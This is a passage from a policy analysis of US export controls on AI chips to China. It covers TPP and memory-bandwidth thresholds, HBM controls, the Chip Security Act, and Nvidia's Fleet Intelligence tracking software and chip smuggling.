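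These are ideal figures that leave out each conversation's KV cache. Including it would favor the H20, because a chip has to read the cache from memory too and the H20 has more room for it. After loading 70 GB of weights, an H20 has 26 GB left and an H100 has 10 GB. A service with long conversations might run out of memory on the H100 long before it reached 300 requests.

Training depends mainly on arithmetic because it processes huge batches of text at once. At peak 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days, while 10,000 H20s would take 78 days. So the limit restricted training, the Bureau's stated concern. But a rule that counts only arithmetic misses much of a chip's usefulness for running a model. It also misses part of reinforcement learning, because H20s could generate the answers while faster chips adjusted the weights.

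### Counting memory in 2025

In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government required an export licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of them. The Commerce Department sent the requirement to companies in letters rather than publishing it as a rule. According to press reports, the thresholds were 1,400 GB a second for memory, 1,100 for inputs and outputs, or 1,700 for the two added together. The H20's memory bandwidth was almost three times the memory threshold.

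The Department could act quickly by letter, but Nvidia had already made or ordered large numbers of H20s and took a $4.5 billion charge. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, which used ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM. Its reported memory bandwidth was 1,398 GB a second, just under the limit of 1,400.

The Trump administration had reversed its restriction on the H20 by July, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

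### The terms for the H200

President Trump loosened the limits further on 8 December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and AMD could sell its MI325X there in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra. The H200 has the same arithmetic performance as the H100, so its total processing performance (TPP) is more than six times the H20's. Its memory is also larger and faster than the H100's.

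The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. Companies still needed a licence, but officials would now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. A chip qualified if its TPP was below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth was below 6,500 GB a second. DRAM is the ordinary type of working memory, and HBM is one form of it. The bandwidth total includes separate memory chips outside the package, so a maker couldn't meet the limit by moving memory out of the package.

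| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Below both 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Nvidia Rubin | About 140,000 | 22,000 | No |

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes the limits as roughly at the level of the H200 and MI325X. The MI325X is much closer to them. Its TPP is within half a percent of the limit, while an H200 could have nearly a third more TPP and still qualify.

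The Bureau also made it hard to design a new chip for these limits. According to its summary, the policy covers only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. An exporter must also show that the total TPP of a product it sends to China will be no more than half the total it has shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China, like the H20, would have no American sales, so its allowance would be zero.

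Exporters had to provide other assurances, for example that no American order would be delayed and that the buyer would keep military users from renting the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory also had to test a sample from every shipment before export, checking the TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and amount of memory in the package. Under the earlier rules, TPP was calculated from the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in its manual or brochure. The laboratory can confirm what a chip can do, but its work ends before the chip reaches the customer.

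Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a Bureau press release that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem." But Chinese demand was doubtful from the start. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, cited a remark by David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, that China was "rejecting" the chip.

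By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s. The journalist Maggie Eastland reports that the company disclosed this on its latest earnings call and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. It still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold in the region in the three months to October. Congress was close to passing the AI Overwatch Act, which is meant to keep chips of the B200's generation from China for at least 18 months. If it becomes law, the line between the H200 and the B200 will be set by statute, and officials will have less freedom to move it.

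### Memory as a controlled product

In December 2024 the Commerce Department put HBM itself under export control, because limits on finished chips did not stop a Chinese company from designing its own processor and buying the memory abroad. A stack needs a licence for export to China if its memory bandwidth density is above 2. This density is the stack's bandwidth in GB per second divided by its area in square millimetres.

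An HBM3 stack supplies about 800 GB a second from an area of roughly 110 mm², a bandwidth density of about 7 GB a second per mm². A common graphics memory chip supplies 64 GB a second from a 168 mm² package, a density of about 0.4. The threshold is 2, and the Department said every HBM stack then in production exceeded it. A maker could get below the threshold only by giving up most of the speed that makes HBM useful, so this limit is harder to design around than the limits on processors.

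The Department made an exception for some stacks with a density below 3.3, under conditions meant to let trusted companies have chips packaged in China. It also left out HBM already packaged with a processor, and the processor's classification determines whether the combined product can be exported. Every H20 sold to China therefore included 96 GB of HBM, although a Chinese chip designer couldn't buy the same stacks separately.

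Most HBM comes from South Korea, so an American rule could work only if it covered foreign factories. The Department applied its rule to HBM made abroad with American technology, which all the leading memory factories depend on.

### What the memory makers stand to gain or lose

The three main HBM suppliers had different amounts to lose from export limits. SK Hynix sold most of its HBM for Nvidia's chips and had little direct business in China. The Chinese government had already barred the products of Micron, an American company, from important infrastructure in 2023. Samsung was the most exposed because it trailed SK Hynix in supplying Nvidia and sold older HBM to Chinese companies. Press reports in 2024 estimated that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year.

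Export limits on processors also affect memory makers. Nvidia reportedly approved Samsung's HBM3 for the H20 before approving it for other chips, so a ban on the H20 also cost Samsung sales. Samsung and SK Hynix had another reason to cooperate with the US government, because both run large memory factories in China and need US permission to bring equipment into them.

Losing Chinese customers costs the three HBM makers little as long as AI companies elsewhere will buy all the HBM they can make. If supply caught up with demand, the makers would have much more reason to press for looser export rules or to design a slower HBM stack for China.

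The same reasoning applies to a meter in the HBM base die. Memory makers would have to build it, and they gain nothing from a circuit that makes customers suspicious. They might be interested if governments let metered HBM into an otherwise closed market. No government has offered this, and Chinese buyers might refuse metered HBM for the same reasons foreign banks had for avoiding the Clipper chip.

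### China's own HBM

Chinese designers have found it hard to replace imported HBM. Huawei's earlier Ascend chips used foreign HBM, some of it bought before the export control on HBM took effect. CSIS cites allegations that Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million processor dies from TSMC. Such dies need fast memory beside them to run large models at a useful speed, so the number of complete accelerators Huawei can make may depend on how many HBM stacks it has.

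In September 2025 Huawei announced that its 2026 chips would have HBM of its own design. The Ascend 950PR, planned for early 2026, was to have 128 GB at 1.6 TB a second. The 950DT, planned for the end of the year, was to have 144 GB at 4 TB a second. At those speeds, reading a 70 GB model would take 44 ms on the 950PR and 17.5 ms on the 950DT, which would match the H20. CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, reportedly aimed to produce HBM3 in 2026.

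These announced speeds and dates don't indicate how much HBM is being made. HBM is difficult to make in volume because a single faulty layer can ruin a stack of eight or twelve. A memory factory can produce a working sample years before it can supply enough HBM for a million accelerators. The export control probably slowed China down, but it also guaranteed a market for any Chinese company that could make HBM, even if the memory was expensive or slow.

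### Accelerators without HBM

Some chips keep the model in SRAM instead of HBM. SRAM is much faster and is made from the same kind of transistors as the processor, spread across the same die. It takes up so much space that each chip can hold only a little.

The first chip from the American company Groq has 230 MB of SRAM, with a bandwidth of 80 TB a second. A 70 GB model would need about 305 of these chips, each holding a small part of the model and passing its results to the next. Reading 230 MB takes 3 microseconds, so reading all 305 chips in turn would take less than 1 ms per token, plus the time to move data between them and do the arithmetic. Cerebras, another American company, makes a processor the size of a dinner plate from an entire silicon wafer. It has 44 GB of SRAM, so two could hold the same model.

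SRAM's speed makes these machines attractive for fast answers, and Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology in December 2025. But they need far more silicon than a GPU to hold the same model, so they are an expensive way around a shortage of HBM.

The 2026 limit on memory bandwidth counts only DRAM, so it does not cover the memory of chips that use SRAM instead. Groq's first chip does 750 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of 6,000, high enough for the 2023 rule to control it. Under the 2026 terms, that TPP is well below the limit of 21,000, and the chip's total DRAM bandwidth is zero, although the SRAM that makes it fast has 12 times the bandwidth that the DRAM limit allows. The conditions on American sales would still apply to it.

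An inspector would have a similar problem, because a meter in the HBM base die can't monitor a chip that has no HBM, and a test that fills the memory with random data would have to cover hundreds of chips at once. But a model spread over 305 chips sends much more traffic over links outside the packages, where a recorder is easier to attach.

### Whether makers should be able to design to a limit

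A published number is useful because an exporter can work out a chip's TPP from a data sheet and a laboratory can test it. Some companies already found the 2022 rule too complicated. One told the Bureau that only a small group of experts could fully understand it, and that others would stop legal sales to be safe. Makers also need to know what they will be allowed to sell because, according to CSIS, designing a leading AI chip costs over $500 million and major changes typically take two to three years.

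Designing a chip to fall just below an export limit is legitimate. If the government has set the limit correctly, it is willing to see such chips exported. The H20 was much worse for training. Sales of weaker chips also bring in money for American companies and keep Chinese developers using Nvidia's software, which is part of Kessler's case for the H200. Without a legal option, buyers would have more reason to turn to Huawei.

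The number in an export rule has to stand for how useful a chip is for AI, which officials can't measure directly. A chipmaker knows its chips far better than the government does, and will cut whatever the rule counts while keeping everything else that customers value. Nvidia could also respond much faster than CSIS's design times suggest, because it disabled parts of existing chips instead of designing new ones. The A800 took about a month. The government took a year to close the gap the A800 used and then about 17 months to restrict the H20, and the chips sold in the meantime stayed in China.

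A rule that counts more features leaves a maker fewer ways around it but also affects more products. The 2023 rule excluded chips not meant for data centres if their TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,300, so the rule still covered it, and Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China. The letters of 2025 avoided a long public process but left companies and the public without an official text. The 2026 terms are probably the best answer so far to custom designs, because they require a chip to sell in the United States first. But they also raised the permitted TPP to almost nine times the H20's, so officials gave up much of the original restriction.

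Like the limits of the 1990s, these thresholds don't restrict how many chips a buyer can connect. Ansari points out that export controls assume someone can stop buyers from combining weaker chips, but don't provide a way to do it. Seven H20s together have slightly more TPP than one H100, along with full-speed links and 672 GB of HBM. In November 2026 the Commerce Department took a first step towards a different kind of limit, with a rule that, according to Eastland, is meant to block Chinese firms from using clusters of chips that could train advanced models. Enforcing this rule requires knowing where the chips are, how their owner has connected them and who is using them, none of which a laboratory can test before export.

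## Nvidia and the Chip Security Act, 2025 to 2026

A laboratory test done before a chip leaves the United States can't show where the chip will be a year later. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to check where their chips are after export. In March 2026 an industry association that includes Nvidia called the bill's requirements potentially infeasible. Eight months later Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to use its own tracking software.

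### What the bill would require

In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga offered a detailed version of the bill as an addition to the House defence bill. Under this version, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Commerce Department would have a year to make a rule:

1. Within 210 days, Commerce would report to Congress on which methods of checking work, what they cost and which ones it plans to propose.
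2. Within 270 days, it would publish draft regulations.
3. Within a year, it would issue the final rule. Any covered chip that a company then exported, or transferred within a foreign country, would need a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted it to a country of concern.

The countries of concern are those under a US arms embargo, which include China, and any others that Commerce adds.

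A "chip security mechanism" doesn't have to be part of the chip. A company could periodically count the chips at the customer's site, or use delay checks with trusted landmarks. It could also rely on written statements from a company that keeps the chips under secure control, normally one headquartered in the United States. The bill calls these statements "attestations", although no chip signs them. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia could therefore probably comply by counting its own GPUs and certifying the result. Commerce could also accept other methods, and ask for stronger ones where it saw more risk.

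The bill covers only data-centre chips outside the United States. Its duties fall on companies that design chips, so TSMC would have none for the chips it makes for Nvidia. The bill doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (which stops a chip from working where it isn't allowed), or a location check that needs new hardware. But it doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring them either, because Commerce would keep its other powers under export law.

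The bill had changed a good deal since the version that Senator Tom Cotton introduced, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days after the bill becomes law | One year |
| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | Any accepted way of showing whether someone has diverted the chip |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Licence holders must report credible information promptly | Commerce may require reports when a check fails |
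| Ways to alter how a smuggled chip works | Commerce must study them | No such study |
| Ways to verify what a chip is computing | Commerce must study them | No such study |
| Waiver to protect American competitiveness | None | Commerce may grant one after notifying Congress |

The dropped study of "workload verification" was the only part of the original bill that dealt with what chips are computing. Without it, the bill covers only where chips are and who has them.

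In both versions, Commerce could keep a register of each chip's location and user, as IAPS had suggested. But a chip needs a security mechanism only when a company exports or transfers it, so a GPU already in Singapore could stay there unchecked for as long as its owner kept it.

### From introduction to the defence bill

Four Republican and four Democratic representatives, including Huizenga, introduced the House version a week after Cotton introduced the Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

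Supporters then tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. In July a news report reproduced in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) described "significant opposition in the tech industry" to the Chip Security Act and two related bills. By November the Senate's defence bill included all three. The Trump administration had commented on some of the proposals but endorsed none, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

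On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to put the three bills in the final defence package. As of 4 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was not law, leaders had not released the final text, and Congress had not passed the package. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the bills had changed little in the last round.

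A provision can still be dropped at this stage. A year earlier, the Senate had included the GAIN AI Act in its defence bill. According to Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips*, the act would have required a chip maker applying for certain export licences to certify that it had offered the chips to American buyers first, that it had no backlog of American orders, that foreign buyers weren't getting better terms, and that they wouldn't use the chips to compete with American companies outside the buyers' own countries.

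Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the GAIN AI Act, with the White House's support, and the final defence bill of December 2025 left the act out. Senator Jim Banks, its sponsor, later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. Eastland reports that at a hearing in December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said American companies should get the most advanced chips. Banks reminded Huang that he had called the act "detrimental" to the country, and Huang said he didn't recall saying that.

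Nvidia had a commercial reason to fight the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American customers delay its foreign sales. The Chip Security Act would give no customer priority and would let Nvidia keep selling to the same approved customers, provided that someone could later check where the chips were.

### The H20 and the suspicion of a backdoor

In July 2025, soon after the US government let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a backdoor. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, so the Chip Security Act was causing Nvidia trouble in China long before any committee voted on it.

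Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied on 5 August in a blog post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, denying that Nvidia's chips had any of these. He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He distinguished built-in kill switches from optional software that the owner controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone.

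A location check that measures delay needs only a signed reply from the chip. Unlike a backdoor, it gives nobody access to the owner's data. But the buyer has to trust that the firmware does nothing else, and Nvidia keeps most of its firmware closed. The German bank would have had the same problem with Clipper. Even if Nvidia publishes the source code of a tracking program, customers still can't inspect all the firmware beneath it.

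Reber's distinction also creates a problem for regulators. Unlike a phone's owner, the owner of a smuggled GPU doesn't want it found, so a check that the owner can switch off will mostly locate chips that haven't been smuggled.

### From optional software to a condition of supply

In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it was working on optional software, which became Fleet Intelligence. TRT World reported that it would work first on Blackwell GPUs and would use their confidential computing features. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, explains that the customer installs a small program on its servers that sends readings from the GPUs to an online service run by Nvidia. There the customer can see each GPU's location, power use, temperature and settings. Nvidia can't use the software to switch a GPU off. Jacobs thought it would do little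 against smuggling because an operator could decline to install it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The association called the requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible, according to Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review.

Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him in private technical discussions, in effect, that of course they could do it, but had never put this in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, so the only evidence for the conversation is the account of Foster, who wants the bill to pass.

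Foster's account is believable, though, because Nvidia had already demonstrated location software to others. The association may have meant something narrower, such as a check that a determined smuggler couldn't defeat, and nobody has shown that such a check exists. But this would be a poor objection to the June 2026 version, which also accepts site visits and written statements from companies. Site visits to data centres may be slow and expensive, but they are possible.

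Nvidia introduced the finished software in May as a way to monitor and optimise large groups of GPUs (NVIDIA, 2026). The company then made it compulsory in two steps. The first required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings better access to scarce chips. Tom's Hardware reported this in early November in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, and said that Nvidia still didn't automatically receive location data from every customer.

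On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. They would use it to show the Commerce Department's auditors which chips they had and where, and Nvidia would also visit sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and didn't explain exactly how auditors would verify locations. It also hadn't announced a penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

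Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Even if all were B200s, they would match about 230,000 H100s in arithmetic performance. That is a little over 1% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates customers had bought from all makers by the end of 2025.

The software is also weaker on older chips. TecnoAndroid reports that it works on the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations but includes signed attestations only for Blackwell and Rubin. On an H100, which is a Hopper chip, the auditor would have to put more trust in software that the owner controls.

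### How much smuggling there is

Nobody has a reliable count of the chips smuggled into China. The best-documented cases are small. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, searched Chinese government purchasing records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Sellers had bundled the chips into larger contracts. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

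The report also gives a much larger figure, $4.6 billion, for the value of all the Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS examined who owns Megaspeed and found possible links to China, but it didn't show that the company had sent those chips there. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. If 1% of its imports had gone to China, that 1% would be worth three times as much as everything C4ADS documented.

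Criminal cases involve larger amounts. TRT World mentions smuggling rings charged with trying to send more than $160 million worth of Nvidia processors to China. New Kerala's *US Panel Advances Chip Security Act to Block AI Semiconductor Smuggling* refers to later Justice Department cases worth billions. These are accusations, and some of the alleged attempts may have failed.

In early October 2026 Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found by authorities and the press was negligible compared with the computing power China already had. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The two statements are compatible, since smuggling can occur on a negligible scale.

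Nvidia's statement seems fair for the shipments that C4ADS documented. The university purchases cost about $30,000 per chip. At that price, $13.4 million would buy about 450 chips, far fewer than the 2 million processor dies that Huawei allegedly obtained from TSMC. But $160 million would buy about 5,300. That is more than twice as many as DeepSeek used to train V3, so a tiny share of a country's computing power can be enough for one developer to train a strong model.

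The larger weakness in Nvidia's claim is that it covered only the diversion that others had found. C4ADS says its totals "almost certainly understate" the real amount, because it counted only chips that the records named explicitly, and smugglers have good reason not to name them. A large programme of location checks would give a better estimate. If Nvidia is right that diversion is negligible, the checks should help to show it.

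Some of the smuggling would fall outside both the bill and the software. According to Tom's Hardware, the diverted shipments contained A100s, H100s and AD102-series GPUs. Fleet Intelligence doesn't support the A100, and the bill would exclude the RTX 4090, a gaming card built on the AD102.

### Why Nvidia might accept tracking

In mid-2025, Nvidia was trying to restart H20 sales in China, and any sign that it supported tracking could have lost it orders. By late 2026, it had stopped selling licensed H200s there and had less business to protect.

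Nvidia earns some money from chips that are later smuggled, because its first customer pays the same whether or not the chip goes on to China. That revenue matters little while buyers elsewhere want every chip the company can make. If supply caught up with demand, Nvidia would lose more by stopping those sales.

Nvidia still needs the trust of buyers in other countries. A government building its own AI data centre may not want an American company, or American auditors, to have a list of its chips. Nvidia has tried to reassure such buyers by publishing the program's source code, letting customers run it themselves and leaving out any way to disable a GPU. A law would help Nvidia in one way, because AMD and other American competitors would have to meet the same requirement and couldn't advertise chips without tracking. Huawei could still do so, which is presumably why the June text includes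 a waiver to protect American competitiveness.

Liability for diverted chips has probably become a stronger reason to track them. Nvidia sells most of its chips to computer makers, which sell finished machines to data centres and cloud companies. Huang told senators that Nvidia has little visibility after the first sale, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. Information about a diverted chip can create a duty to report it or stop selling to the customer, so a company might once have preferred not to know more. But The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* notes that export law treats wilful avoidance as knowledge. A record of regular checks would help Nvidia show that it hadn't avoided finding out.

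The Megaspeed case shows how hard it can be to get that record. In the autumn of 2026 Huang said that Nvidia had counted all of its GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. In December he told senators that Nvidia had suspended shipments to Megaspeed after learning that it wasn't permitted to open certain boxes at one site. Delay checks wouldn't have shown what was in the boxes either, because a GPU can't respond to them while it's in a box.

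Cost is unlikely to be a serious obstacle to tracking. IAPS estimated that a worldwide set of landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years. Spread over 100,000 GPUs, that is less than $10 per chip, and each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Site visits and investigations would cost far more, but the company could concentrate them on customers whose chips had stopped responding.

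The software is also useful to honest customers. According to Jacobs, it can reveal faults such as short power surges, hot spots, slow links between GPUs, and servers with the wrong settings. A company with 50,000 GPUs in several countries would want to know about these faults, and would need an inventory anyway. Reuters reported in May 2025, citing two people with knowledge of Google's operations, that Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips for security. Intel's Pentium III serial number offered most home users no comparable benefit.

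This helps explain why Nvidia could build the tool before any law required it. It doesn't explain why Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some customers, since those customers could have chosen it for its practical benefits.

Political pressure explains the timing better. The Megaspeed investigation had become a public controversy, and Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, then returned 11 days later. Nvidia announced the new requirement the following week, three days before his Senate hearing. The Democrats had also won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes members of Congress who were eager to start investigations.

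Nvidia has reason to expect tougher proposals than the Chip Security Act. Foster says he will introduce a bill next year that would require each advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify it before going online. The bill resembles the licensing schemes that Petrie and RAND's researchers have studied, and it would give the government the kind of control over working chips that Reber rejected in his post. By showing that software and site visits are enough, Nvidia might persuade Congress not to go further. Nvidia would also gain influence over the Commerce Department's rule, because officials would find it easier to adopt a system already in use than to design one.

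### The case for the bill and the case against it

Supporters of the Chip Security Act can now cite Nvidia's own evidence. An export licence depends on a promise about where a chip will go and who will use it. If the maker can't see what happens after the first sale, and the export control agency has few inspectors, the government often can't tell whether the buyer kept the promise. The bill would require someone to check, and would let companies choose among existing methods.

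Some supporters also expect the bill to help exports. Cotton's original text anticipated more flexible rules and larger shipments for countries whose chips officials could account for, and the June version directed Commerce to recommend ways to achieve this. A Malaysian data centre that could prove where its GPUs were might then get its next delivery sooner. Faster delivery would give honest buyers a direct reason to cooperate, but neither version guaranteed it.

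Critics make a good argument that the burden would fall on honest customers, who would install the software, let inspectors in and accept some risk to their privacy, while a smuggler could buy through a shell company and keep the chips offline. Any program that reports on every GPU in a data centre would also be a target for hackers, and the bill would have Commerce examine whether security mechanisms could introduce new vulnerabilities. By the time a smuggled chip stopped responding, it might already be in China, where nobody could switch it off.

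Foreign buyers might also doubt that the bill's limits would last. The first version called for a Commerce study of ways to alter smuggled chips, and one of the bill's sponsors already plans a licensing law. A buyer choosing equipment that will run for five years has to consider what Congress might later require through a firmware update.

The Business Times instead considers the strongest objection to be that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its chips. This is an argument against sales bans, such as the one in the AI Overwatch Act. The Chip Security Act wouldn't ban any sales, so it would help Huawei only if tracking drove away customers who could otherwise have bought American chips.

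Even a perfect tracking system would miss Chinese companies that rent GPUs abroad. The Commerce Department addressed this separately with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or certain other countries. The rule also requires licences, with some exceptions, for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

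Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s or 86 Rubin GPUs. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has about 10 million, so a data centre could rent one full rack, but not two, to Chinese companies and stay below the threshold. Unlike the earlier export limits, this threshold applies to total TPP, so splitting the work among weaker chips wouldn't avoid it.

Enforcing it depends mainly on the cloud company's records. The company knows how many GPUs each customer rents, but a Chinese developer could rent through a firm registered elsewhere. C4ADS had to trace ownership through corporate records to find Megaspeed's possible links to China. Cloud companies would have to do similar work on their customers, and would lose business whenever they found a reason to refuse one.
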